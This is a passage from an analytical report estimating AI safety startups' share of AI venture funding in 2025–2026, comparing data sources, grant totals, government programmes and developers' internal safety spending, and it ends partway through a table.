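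The largest developers may soon drop out of the venture capital figures. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for stock-market listings by mid-2026, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June. Once a company is listed, the money it raises by selling shares no longer counts as venture capital. Safety's share of venture investment in AI could then jump even if funding for safety startups and total spending on AI stayed the same.

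### Why sources disagree about AI's share

Published estimates of AI's share of worldwide venture investment in 2025 range from just over a quarter to 61%. The low figure comes from a summary by the consultancy Bain, *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026). CB Insights, a market-research company, put the share at 51% for the year up to the third quarter, according to Foley & Lardner's *What’s new in venture capital?* (2025). PitchBook put it at "more than half", according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026).

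| Source | Coverage | AI's share of venture money |
|---|---|---|
| Bain | World, 2025 | More than 25% |
| CB Insights, in Foley & Lardner | World, 2025 to third quarter | 51% |
| PitchBook, in SiliconANGLE | World, 2025 | More than 50% |
| OECD | World, 2025 | 61% |
| PitchBook and NVCA | United States, 2025 | 65.5% |
| Crunchbase, in International Business Times | World, third quarter of 2026 | 64% |
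| PitchBook and NVCA | United States, first half of 2026 | 86% |

Bain's and the OECD's figures probably differ mostly because they define an AI company differently, since both cover the whole world in the same year. The AI share in Bain's figures rose from 7% in 2023 to more than a quarter in 2025, which would make sense if its definition mainly includes companies built around recent models. The OECD's keyword searches can also find older businesses that have added AI to their products.

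PitchBook applies its AI label broadly. Its report with NVCA lists 15 of the most valuable private US companies and labels 13 of them "AI & machine learning", including Stripe, which processes payments, and Polymarket, where people bet on future events. If the report's AI total includes every company with that label, some of the money has little to do with building AI. Founders also have a financial reason to call their companies AI companies when they plausibly can. In the first half of 2026, the median US company raising a Series A was valued at $83 million before the investment if it was an AI company and $44 million if it wasn't, though AI companies may deserve the higher valuation.

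The safety share depends on how AI companies are defined. If safety companies raised a hypothetical $1 billion in a year, that would be about 0.4% of the OECD's AI total for 2025. It would be about 0.9% if AI companies received only a quarter of the OECD's $427.1 billion in venture investment.

AI's share of venture investment is higher in the United States than worldwide. According to the OECD, US companies received about 75% of AI venture money in 2025, followed by companies in the EU (6%), China (5%) and the United Kingdom (5%). CB Insights put the US share at 85% for the first three quarters. Comparing a worldwide count of safety companies with a US total for AI, or the reverse, would give a share that is accurate for neither the United States nor the world.

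The providers also disagree about total venture investment. CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) counts $470.2 billion for 2025, between the OECD's total and PitchBook's. For the first half of 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half as AI boom accelerates* (Riley, 2026) gives a figure $50 billion below KPMG's. *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives $698.3 billion for the first three quarters, about $33 billion below the sum of KPMG's quarterly figures.

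Some of these differences come from rules about which deals count. PitchBook includes investments by both individuals and firms, and deals that combine shares with loans, but excludes money that companies receive through a startup training programme. Timing also affects the figures. Investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round, so the headline figure overstated the new money.

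Figures for a quarter can also change long after it ends. In October 2025, *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (Chauhan, 2025) reported from Crunchbase's data that AI had taken 46% of the $97 billion in venture funding that quarter. A year later, the comparison in International Business Times implied a share of 50% for the same quarter. Crunchbase may have learned of more AI deals or relabelled some companies.

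### The part played by corporate investors

Operating companies invest in relatively few startups, but they take part in most of the largest rounds. In the first half of 2026 they joined 21.1% of US venture deals, the lowest share in a decade. Yet those deals accounted for 82.6% of the money invested, up from 65.1% in 2025 (both percentages exclude deals with unknown investors). PitchBook and NVCA think many companies are investing less often because they are saving cash for their own rising AI costs.

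Worldwide, venture rounds with a corporate investor totaled $274.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $149.1 billion in the second, according to KPMG. Together they made up about three quarters of all venture investment. These figures count the full value of each round, however small the corporate investor's share. Dropping these rounds to exclude corporate money would cut the first-quarter total from $333 billion to $58 billion and also exclude a great deal of other investors' money.

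Fundraising figures also suggest that much of the money comes from outside venture firms. US venture funds raised about $691 billion from 2021 to 2025, while US startups raised almost $1.3 trillion. In the first half of 2026, the funds raised $72.4 billion and the startups $412.7 billion. Funds can also spend money they raised earlier, and foreign funds invest in US startups, but the gap is so wide that corporations, asset managers, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds must have supplied much of the difference. Three venture firms (Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital) raised 48% of the $72.4 billion.

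The OECD and PitchBook both count corporate venture investment as venture capital, and PitchBook also counts shares that a company buys directly, without a separate investment arm. An analyst could reasonably class this money as corporate spending instead, which would change the representation ratio. The earlier invented example started with venture capital supplying 20% of AI investment and a ratio of 1.25. Suppose corporations provided half of that venture money but none of the venture money for safety. Reclassifying the corporate money would halve venture capital's share of AI investment to 10% and double the ratio to 2.5.

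Corporate investors may also want something besides a profit on their shares. A chip maker or cloud provider can gain a large customer by investing in a model developer. A small company that tests models would buy much less from them, although a cloud provider might still want to offer the company's product to its own customers.

### Where the categories put safety

Like the OECD's list of industries, the breakdowns by KPMG and by PitchBook and NVCA have no line for AI safety, explainability or governance. KPMG's sector charts do not separate AI from other software, so a company that tests models for dangerous behaviour could be in the same category as one that sells accounting software. Crunchbase's ranking of sectors for the third quarter of 2025 counted AI as a single sector and placed it ahead of hardware ($16.2 billion) and healthcare and biotech ($15.8 billion).

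PitchBook gives each company several labels. Anthropic has "AI & machine learning", "Big Data" and "software as a service", while OpenAI and Databricks have those three and "mobile". The labels describe technologies and ways of selling, so they cannot be used to distinguish a developer that spends heavily on safety from one that spends nothing. Adding the labels' totals together would also count the same investment more than once. For example, if a company with three labels raised $100 million, the sum would include $300 million.

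Merged categories also hide changes in funding. If an interpretability company raised $50 million and the OECD placed it under IT infrastructure and hosting, the round would make up about 0.05% of that category's 2025 total. Funding for such companies could triple or stop without visibly changing the total. The published totals also would not show a shift of money from tools that explain models to tools that protect them from hackers. The OECD's proposed study of investors' criteria would also examine whether standard terms for trustworthy AI could help investors compare companies. Such terms might eventually let the data providers track investment in trustworthy AI.

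Anyone adding a safety category would have to decide whether to put Anthropic in it. Anthropic's $65 billion round was 29% of all venture money invested worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. Including it would have made safety one of the best-funded areas of venture capital that quarter, but most of the money counted would have been for building and running models.

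## The share of AI venture money that reaches safety companies

Safety companies received between 0.05% and 5% of the venture money invested in AI in 2025, depending on which companies count. A single Anthropic funding round accounts for nearly all of the higher figure. The shares below are all percentages of the OECD's total of $258.7 billion.

| Count | What it includes | Raised in 2025 | Safety share |
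|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Goodfire and Irregular | $130 million | 0.05% |
| Market | 25 rounds listed by New Market Pitch | $626 million | 0.24% |
| Wide, without model developers | 40 rounds from several lists | $858 million | 0.33% |
| Wide | The same 40 rounds and Anthropic's $13 billion round | $13.9 billion | 5.4% |

### The market count

New Market Pitch lists 54 funding rounds, worth $369 million in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in early 2026. For 2025 the calculation is

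> Safety share = $626 million ÷ $258,700 million = 0.24%

or $2.42 of every $1,000 that venture investors put into AI.

New Market Pitch's customers are founders and investors, who are more likely to pay for a report on a large, growing market, so it has a reason to include companies generously. Its 80% rule gives it discretion to do so, because few companies publish a breakdown of their activity and New Market Pitch doesn't show how it judged them. It says it leaves out general tools for running machine-learning systems, but its list includes Airia and nexos.ai, whose products also connect and manage a company's AI models, and Polygraf AI, which supplies small language models for defence and intelligence work.

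Four rounds make up 61% of the 2025 total: $100 million each for LMArena, Noma Security and Airia, and $80 million for Irregular. The amounts look reliable. New Market Pitch cites a press release for LMArena, and its separate list, *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market*, cites Noma's and Airia's own announcements. The only source for Irregular is a news report. But Airia's $100 million came from one of its co-founders, so it is hardly venture capital in the usual sense. Without it, the safety share falls to 0.20%.

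LMArena ranks chatbots by showing people answers from two models and asking which they prefer. The votes can provide something about how safely a model behaves, but they mostly measure how good an answer looks to the reader. A confident, well-written answer can win even if it is wrong. Leaving out LMArena also lowers the 2025 share to 0.20%, and leaving out both companies lowers it to 0.16%. Leaving out LMArena has a larger effect in 2026, when it raised another $150 million, about a third of all the money on the list for that year.

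Other errors in the list understate the share. It includes Goodfire's $150 million round from February 2026 but not its $50 million round from April 2025, and Braintrust's 2024 round but not its $80 million round from February 2026. Both missing rounds appear in a market overview that New Market Pitch itself published in June 2026. Adding Goodfire's 2025 round would raise that year's share to 0.26%.

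The separate list defines AI safety almost identically, so comparing it with the main list gives a sense of how much the totals depend on judgment. It has 33 deals worth $817 million from the start of 2025 to March 2026. The main list also has 33 deals for that period, but they are worth $1,058 million. Only 19 deals, worth $645 million, appear on both. The separate list leaves out Goodfire, Irregular and LMArena's 2025 round, and includes companies such as Keycard, which controls what AI agents can access ($38 million), and GetReal Security, which detects deepfakes ($17.5 million). It also contains at least one mistake, giving $102 million as the combined size of five rounds that Lightspeed Venture Partners joined, although LMArena's alone was $150 million.

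Its 2025 deals total $544 million, or 0.21% of AI venture money. Combining the two lists and removing duplicates gives 38 rounds and $796 million for the year. Adding Goodfire's missing round and a $12 million seed round by Arcade.dev, which manages AI agents' permissions, brings the total to $858 million, or 0.33%. Many of the added companies sell security, so this total is closer to a wide count that excludes the model developers. A reasonable range for the market count is therefore about 0.16% to 0.33%.

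The choice of denominator could change the result further. New Market Pitch and the OECD identify companies differently, so the "share" is a ratio of two separate estimates, and some companies in the numerator may not be in the denominator. With Bain's much lower estimate of how much venture investment goes to AI, the $626 million would be about 0.59% of the AI total.

Regional comparisons are even less reliable. New Market Pitch places 88% of the 2025 money in North America, but it lists Noma Security under the Middle East in 2024 and under North America in 2025. If Noma's $100 million were counted under the Middle East, North America's share would be 72%, close to the 75% of AI venture money that the OECD attributes to the United States. European safety companies raised $56 million, about 0.19% of what AI companies in the EU and the United Kingdom raised. The list has no Chinese companies.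 It may have missed some because its sources are mostly in English, but excluding China's $13.9 billion from total AI venture investment would raise the worldwide safety share only to 0.26%.

### Evaluation, interpretability, monitoring and governance

New Market Pitch sorts its companies into six categories. Adding up the individual rounds gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Category | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 | Share of all three |
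|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk platforms (governance and much security) | 135 | 254 | 41 | 30% |
| Evaluation | 103 | 124 | 153 | 26% |
| Monitoring | 78 | 100 | 88 | 19% |
| Model robustness (includes interpretability) | 0 | 100 | 150 | 17% |
| Guardrails | 51 | 21 | 0 | 5% |
| Red teaming (adversarial testing) | 3 | 28 | 7 | 3% |

LMArena accounts for all of the apparently steady growth in evaluation funding. The other evaluation companies on the list raised $103 million in 2024, $24 million in 2025 and $3 million in early 2026. Including Braintrust's missing round would raise the early 2026 figure to $83 million.

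Governance is the category closest to responsible AI, but the table greatly overstates its funding. In 2025, 88% of the money under "risk platforms" went to Airia, Aurascape, nexos.ai, Virtue AI and Polygraf AI, which mostly sell security or tools for managing AI use. Judging by New Market Pitch's one-line descriptions, only Darwin AI, Portal26, Trustible and AI Score were mainly governance businesses. Those four raised about $30 million in total, compared with about $44 million for the equivalent group in 2024, which included Credo AI. Governance funding on this list therefore fell by about a third, while the total rose by 70%.

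The fall may only reflect which companies New Market Pitch found. Adding Modulos and Singulr AI, two governance companies on its other list, would bring the 2025 total to about $50 million, the same amount Goodfire raised for interpretability that year. On these figures, explainability and responsible AI each received about 20 cents of every $1,000 of AI venture money.

### The narrow count

An independent researcher's dataset on the history of AI safety offers one starting point for a narrow count. It covers 2005 to June 2026 and contains 323 events, each with a primary source. The researcher kept venture investment apart from grants and arrived at a venture total of $268.5 million for five companies:

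- Protect AI, $108.5 million
- HiddenLayer, $50 million
- Goodfire, $50 million
- Gray Swan, $40 million
- Lakera, $20 million

Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Lakera mainly defend AI systems against attack, so their two thirds of the money falls outside the narrow count. The remaining $90 million went to Goodfire and Gray Swan. The dataset omits Goodfire's 2026 round and Irregular's $80 million, which together total more than twice that $90 million.

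The $268.5 million also covers several years. Protect AI's figure is probably the sum of several rounds, since New Market Pitch lists its 2024 round at $60 million. The $268.5 million equals 0.10% of the OECD's total for 2025, but this percentage compares several years of safety funding with one year of AI funding.

Picking companies individually, one year at a time, works better. In 2025 Goodfire raised $50 million, and Irregular, which tests the most advanced models for misuse in cyberattacks, raised $80 million. Their combined $130 million is 0.05% of AI venture money. Excluding Irregular as a security company would lower the share to 0.02%. Adding Haize Labs, which stress-tests AI systems before release, and the four red-teaming companies on New Market Pitch's list to the original two would raise it to 0.07%. Small rounds that neither list includes could raise the figure somewhat, but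 reaching even 0.1% would take another $129 million on top of the $130 million.

In the first half of 2026, Goodfire raised $150 million and Gray Swan raised $40 million. Gray Swan tests models and agents by attacking them, and it says every major frontier lab uses its platform. According to Crunchbase's figures, AI companies raised $242 billion in the first quarter (Digital Applied, 2026) and more than 70% of $205 billion, or at least $143.5 billion, in the second (Riley). The two companies' $190 million is about 0.05% of the combined $385.5 billion, the same share as in 2025.

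Goodfire accounted for 79% of that $190 million, and it might not remain independent. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times after OpenAI's models caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. They considered a price at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. If a model developer bought Goodfire, it would fund Goodfire's research from its own budget, and the narrow count could drop to almost nothing even if the same people continued the same work.

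### Whether to count Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic

Safe Superintelligence's $5 billion was about 4.9% of the $102 billion that AI companies raised in the third quarter of 2026, and eight times the whole market count for 2025. The amount is uncertain, however. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the money came from the chip maker Nvidia and that neither company disclosed a figure. The $5 billion figure comes from people familiar with the deal, who described it as a commitment to invest, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Wallstreetcn's *报道：英伟达将向Ilya Sutskever的AI研究实验室投资50亿美元*.

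The case for counting the company is that safety is its stated purpose. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it to develop advanced AI more responsibly. It has no product, no revenue and no plans to sell anything soon, so its researchers have no customers to distract them from that work. A startup that sells chatbot filters has a weaker claim to be working on the dangers of superintelligence, yet it would clearly qualify for the market count.

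However, the money will mostly buy computing power. The company said Nvidia's investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, because "our research is worth scaling". Large-scale training makes a model more capable whether or not it also makes it safer. Outsiders cannot judge how much the work will improve safety relative to capability, because the company keeps its research private. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) reports that Nvidia will get access to this research. Other developers won't be able to use any safety methods that the company keeps private.

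The deal also gives Safe Superintelligence access to Nvidia's newest computing platform, and a good part of the $5 billion may well return to Nvidia as payment for it. An analyst who separates corporate investment from venture capital would exclude the deal because Nvidia is a corporate investor, whatever the research turned out to be.

Anthropic is harder to classify. It publishes interpretability research and was an early investor in Goodfire, but it also sells some of the world's most capable models and raises money on a scale that only computing costs can explain. Counting its rounds in full makes the wide count swing wildly from one quarter to the next:

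| Quarter | AI venture money (Crunchbase) | Largest round by a developer that names safety as its purpose | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $45 billion | Anthropic, $13 billion | 29% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $242 billion | Anthropic, $30 billion | 12% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | At least $143.5 billion | Anthropic, $65 billion | Up to 45% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $102 billion | Safe Superintelligence, $5 billion | 4.9% |

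The first row uses the figures that Chauhan reported at the time. The $30 billion is the $217 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the first half of 2026, minus OpenAI's $122 billion and Anthropic's $65 billion. The wide count mostly reflects when Anthropic raises money, so its fall of nine tenths between June and September doesn't show that investors' interest in safety fell by that much.

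Another weakness of relying on a company's stated purpose is that the result depends on wording rather than spending. If OpenAI had kept the word "safely" in its mission statement, a lenient analyst could have counted its $122 billion as safety funding too, and the wide share for the first half of 2026 would have risen from about 25% to 56%.

A better measure would count only the part of a developer's money that pays for safety work, but developers don't publish that figure. Anthropic raised about $95 billion in the first half of 2026. The safety and AI security startups known to have raised money in the same period, including Braintrust, Gray Swan and Arcade.dev, took in about $620 million. If Anthropic spends more than 0.7% of what it raised on safety, more venture money will go to its safety work than to all of those startups combined. At 5%, the starting share of computing power for safety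 in Gan's hypothetical model, Anthropic's safety spending would be $4.75 billion, more than seven times what the startups raised.

That is a strong reason to think the market count leaves out some of what venture capital does for safety, but it doesn't justify counting the full amount of Anthropic's funding rounds as safety investment.

### Leaving out mega-deals, and counting deals instead of dollars

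Without mega-deals, the comparison is between safety startups and companies closer to their size. The safety funding in the market count equals 0.9% of the roughly $70 billion that went into smaller AI deals in 2025, nearly four times its share of all AI venture money.

This result depends on where the mega-deal threshold is set. LMArena, Noma Security and Airia each raised exactly $100 million, so their rounds don't count as mega-deals. If the threshold were a dollar lower, all three would be excluded and the share would be about 0.5%. Excluding the largest fundraisers also changes the share for the first quarter of 2026. Four companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, raised $188 billion of the $242 billion that went to AI companies that quarter, according to Digital Applied. The safety companies on New Market Pitch's list raised 0.18% of the total and 0.8% of the remaining $54 billion.

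Safety companies' share of deals differs from their share of the money. The average AI deal in the OECD's data was $35.8 million in 2025, which implies about 7,200 deals. New Market Pitch's 25 rounds are 0.35% of these, and the longer list of 40 rounds is 0.55%.

Safety companies' share of deals is higher than their share of dollars because their average round was smaller than the AI average, at $25 million. But their median round was larger, at $9 million against $5 million for AI as a whole. Some of this difference probably comes from how New Market Pitch built its list, since small rounds get less press coverage and the list excludes the very smallest. Even so, there is no sign in the figures that investors offer safety startups unusually small amounts. The safety share is low mainly because the lists include few safety companies and none of them raises billions.

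That fits the view that the field lacks founders but doesn't prove it, because the lists contain only companies that raised money. These figures would be the same if investors had turned down hundreds of safety startups in 2025.

### Whether the share has fallen

The market count rose by 70% between 2024 and 2025. The safety share fell only if AI venture investment grew faster than that, which would mean it was below about $153 billion in 2024, given the OECD's figure of $258.7 billion for 2025. By one estimate, AI investment grew by 72% that year, in which case the safety share hardly changed.

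New Market Pitch reports that funding more than quadrupled, from $96 million in four deals "through May 2025" to $439 million in nine deals "through May 2026". Its own table doesn't support those dates. The $96 million covers only January to April 2025, and the table lists three more rounds in May, including LMArena's $100 million, that would raise the total to $214.5 million. The latest 2026 round in the table is also from April, and Gray Swan's $40 million round from May is missing. Funding did more than quadruple between the first four months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, but with May included in both years, it little more than doubled.

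AI investment was growing quickly at the same time. Digital Applied's figures imply that AI companies raised about $66 billion in the first quarter of 2025, against $242 billion a year later. What happened to the safety share depends on which list supplies the numerator:

| Numerator | First quarter of 2025 | Share | First quarter of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Market Pitch's main list | $50 million | 0.08% | $432 million | 0.18% |
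| Its separate list | $80 million | 0.12% | $273 million | 0.11% |
| Both, without duplicates | $130 million | 0.20% | $433 million | 0.18% |

The $50 million in the first row is a single round by Aurascape, which one list dates to March 2025 and the other to the second quarter. Moving it into the second quarter would lower the combined share for early 2025 to 0.12% and turn a slight fall into a clear rise. Quarterly trends in safety funding are therefore weak evidence of investors' priorities.

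The first nine months of 2026 give a firmer result because they cover a longer period. AI companies raised about $488 billion in that time, by Crunchbase's count. Safety companies would have needed about $1.18 billion to keep the 0.24% share they had in 2025. Their known rounds in New Market Pitch's lists and overview add up to $620 million. Alice's $140 million round in August (Alice (2026)) brings the total to $760 million, or 0.16% of what AI companies raised.

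Known safety funding in nine months already exceeds the total for 2025, but its share of AI venture money appears to have fallen by about a third. Another $420 million of safety funding would erase that drop. That much could be missing, since neither list covers May to September, and two or three rounds the size of Alice's would account for most of it.

The comparison also mixes databases, because the 2025 share is based on the OECD's total for AI venture investment and the 2026 share on Crunchbase's. Crunchbase counted $440 billion of venture investment in all industries in 2025, according to Riley. If half of that went to AI, roughly the proportion in the quarters with available figures, the 2025 share would be 0.28% instead of 0.24%, and the fall since then would be steeper.

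Much of the fall comes from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Without their rounds from the first half of the year, known safety funding in 2026 is 0.28% of AI venture money. The 2025 share is 0.32% without that year's five largest AI deals. A single uncounted $140 million safety round in 2026 would close the gap.

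## Venture capital's share of all money for AI safety

Venture capital's representation ratio for 2025 was between about 0.3 and 1.3 using the market count of safety, and between 0.07 and 0.4 using the narrow count. A ratio of 1 would mean that venture capital supplied the same share of safety money as of AI investment. The ranges are wide mainly because AI developers disclose very little about their own safety spending, much less than grant-makers do.

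### Grants

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide kept by a platform for public grant applications, lists 13 philanthropic funders. Their totals, in millions of dollars, come to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
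| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 |

Manifund describes many of its numbers as best guesses and warns that some money appears in two rows. The double counting is probably small for 2025. One fund, for instance, made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund's platform, so that sum could appear twice.

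The Coefficient Giving figure matters much more, since it makes up 72% of the 2025 total. Manifund calculated it by adding two funds, one of which, worth $85 million, covers global catastrophic risks in general. Leaving that fund out lowers the total for all funders to about $480 million. But Coefficient's public database omits some AI grants. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and training new people for the field in 2025, while the database lists $324 million for its whole AI fund. Adding the difference to the original total, along with $7 million from the Future of Life Institute that Manifund's table leaves out, gives about $600 million.

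The 2026 total is much less certain, because two entries make up two thirds of it. Coefficient's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, and by mid-October its database listed only $287 million in grants for the year from the same two funds. That figure excludes a $160 million grant that Coefficient announced in July to an organisation called Resolution. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list by November. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience, but counting pledges as spending would greatly overstate safety funding.

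### Government programmes

Governments rarely report safety spending by year. The independent researcher's dataset that gave a starting point for the narrow count lists $159 million from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models; $74 million from ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research; $36.5 million from Canada; $20 million from the US National Science Foundation; and $19.7 million from Australia. These total about $309 million over several years, or $62 million a year if spread evenly over five years and $155 million a year if spread over two.

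The researcher concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but Manifund's figures suggest otherwise. The dataset lists only $335 million in grants from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026. That is less than Coefficient alone gave in 2025, so the dataset must be missing a large part of the philanthropic money.

Some programmes also mix sources. The UK institute's Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million, with contributions from Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others. Nobody publishes how much each contributor gave, so the total can't be divided between governments, foundations and companies. Other support comes in kind. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years.

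### Safety spending inside AI companies

Anthropic has come closest of any developer to disclosing what it spends on safety. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they divide their computing power. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

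Safety research's 6% share of computing may understate its share of effort. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing than training a new model. Safety researchers could, for example, be 15% of the research staff and use only 6% of the chips. The estimate also covers only one week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. Some safety research makes models more capable too, so people could reasonably label the same project differently.

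Turning the percentage into dollars takes two more numbers. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, of which computing and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion. Gan cites an estimate that about 60% of the company's computing money that year went to research and development. If the July 2026 safety share also held in 2025, then

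> Safety computing = $7.33 billion × 60% × 6% ≈ $264 million

This estimate leaves out the salaries of Anthropic's safety researchers and everything other developers spent, so it is low for the industry unless Anthropic's safety share was much smaller in 2025.

A high estimate could count 6% of everything Anthropic and OpenAI spent as safety spending. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, using accounts that the writer Ed Zitron made public and the *Financial Times* verified. Six per cent of the two companies' combined costs is $2.8 billion. This estimate is generous to both companies, because their costs include serving customers and OpenAI has not published a comparable safety share. But it leaves out Google, Meta and xAI, so the industry's safety spending could be higher.

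Better figures may take time to appear. Six AI and chip companies agreed to monitoring and outside audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, but Gan notes that the accord does not specify an amount of computing power for safety research.

Developers' own spending on safety is probably growing faster than any other source of funding. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development budget at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, the company spent $584 million on it, slightly more than the funders on Manifund's list together gave in all of 2025.

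### Total investment in AI

The ratio also requires a total for AI investment. That total is the OECD's $258.7 billion for venture capital, which already includes corporate venture investment, plus spending by governments and by large technology companies on data centres and chips.

Capital spending is the largest addition and the least certain. Statista, a data publisher, expected big technology companies' AI spending to reach $725 billion in 2026, according to a headline in *FinanceHarness* (2026), a paper on automated financial research. The headline doesn't show which companies or costs it covers. For 2025, the calculation below assumes a low of $250 billion and a high of $450 billion, or about 34% and 62% of the 2026 figure. The low assumption allows for the part of these companies' budgets that goes to warehouses and ordinary computing. Neither assumption comes from company accounts.

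The amount of public spending counted depends on how broadly one defines AI investment. Fonteneau and colleagues' main estimate for 2023 includes roughly $75 billion of public money, but that figure mostly measures skills and training and covers only the EU. The high case uses it as a stand-in for public money worldwide, while the low case leaves public money out.

Adding these sums counts some computing power twice. If a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre, and a developer then pays it $3 billion of venture money to use the machines, a total of $13 billion is too high because the $3 billion helps pay for the data centre.

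The overlap in 2025 was about $15 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together, estimated from their accounts. OpenAI had $34 billion in costs, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft. Its revenue covered about 38% of its costs. If investors' money covered the other 62% of every bill, investors paid roughly $10 billion of what Microsoft received. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's investors paid 64% of its $7.33 billion computing bill, or $4.7 billion.

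That is only 6% of the year's AI venture money, partly because developers don't spend what they raise straight away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Subtracting each funding round in full from the total would therefore remove far too much.

Long-term contracts don't belong in the total either. Almazora reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of which it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Most of these payments are due years from now. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both investors in Anthropic and its suppliers, so the same money can be counted as corporate venture capital, then as cloud revenue, and later as capital spending on more data centres.

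### The ratio for 2025

The lower ratio combines a small AI total with high estimates of non-venture spending on safety. The higher ratio does the opposite. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Input | For the lower ratio | For the higher ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Venture money for AI | 258.7 | 258.7 |
| Technology companies' capital spending | 250 | 450 |
| Public money for AI | 0 | 75 |
| Overlap from cloud payments | −15 | −15 |
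| **All AI money** | **494** | **769** |
| Grants for safety | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Government money for safety | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Developers' own safety spending | 2.80 | 0.26 |
| **Safety money from outside venture capital** | **3.55** | **0.81** |

Venture capital's share of all AI money is 52% in the first column and 34% in the second. Safety startups raised $626 million under the market count and $130 million under the narrow count, so the highest ratio for the market count is

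> (0.626 ÷ 1.433) ÷ (258.7 ÷ 768.7) = 43.7% ÷ 33.7% = 1.30

Both counts use the same figures for grants, governments and developers. These figures include work on policy and training that the narrow count would exclude, so the narrow ratios are somewhat too low.

How one treats developers' own spending changes the answer more than any other choice:

| Treatment of developers' own safety spending | Narrow count | Market count |
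|---|---|---|
| Count it as the developers' money | 0.07 to 0.41 | 0.29 to 1.30 |
| Leave it out | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.87 to 1.59 |
| Count it, and credit investors with the part they financed | 0.50 to 1.60 | 0.92 to 1.77 |

The first row best fits the question of whether investors fund safety companies. In that row, venture capital is clearly under-represented in the narrow count. In the market count, the ratio could be above or below 1, though below seems more likely. Even with every other input at the value most favourable to venture capital, the ratio exceeds 1 only if developers spent less than about $690 million on safety in 2025. Anthropic's research computing accounts for $264 million of that. Gan cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about half of its computing money on research that year. If most of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were for computing, and it gave safety the same 6% as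 Anthropic, it would add about $510 million, taking the two companies' total above $690 million.

The market count is also biased upward because it includes software that a bank buys to monitor its AI systems, while the safety total omits what the bank spends on its own staff to do the same job. If companies outside the AI industry spent $1 billion on such in-house work in 2025, the highest ratio would fall from 1.30 to 0.76.

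There is a reasonable argument for the last row. Investors covered about 64% of Anthropic's costs in 2025 and 62% of OpenAI's, so a proportional split credits them with the same shares of each company's safety spending. On this view, venture capital funds safety roughly in proportion to its share of AI investment, or above it, under the market count, and may do so even under the narrow count. However, the split is only a convention, and the safety total still omits Google and Meta, which can pay for safety research out of their profits. Including them would lower these ratios.

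A ratio above 1 would mean that venture investors devote a larger share of their AI money to safety than other funders do, but safety could still be poorly funded. In the case that gives a ratio of 1.30, venture investors put $2.42 of every $1,000 of their AI money into safety, and other funders put in $1.58. Even the largest safety total in these calculations, about $4.2 billion, is 1.4% of the $300 billion a year that Jones's model supports for the United States alone.

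The ratio also appears to have fallen in 2026, even though safety startups raised more money. A simplified calculation using Manifund's grants, Anthropic's safety spending and the midpoint of the two capital-spending assumptions gives about 1.0 for 2025 under the market count. For the first nine months of 2026, three quarters of the expected grants and capital spending, Anthropic's half-year figure extended to nine months, and the $760 million that safety startups are known to have raised give about 0.53, or 0.61 if only half of Coefficient's $1 billion goes to AI. Most of the fall comes from larger grants and Anthropic's growing budget. These figures are rough, partly because the Anthropic estimate covers only computing for 2025 but its whole research budget for 2026.

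### What grants, public programmes and venture rounds buy

The representation ratio treats every safety dollar as equivalent, but funders pay for very different things. The sizes alone show it:

| Source of money | Typical amount | What it usually pays for |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact rapid grant | $3,000 on average | A small project, an event or computing time |
| BlueDot Impact career grant | $59,000 on average | One person's move into full-time safety or biosecurity work |
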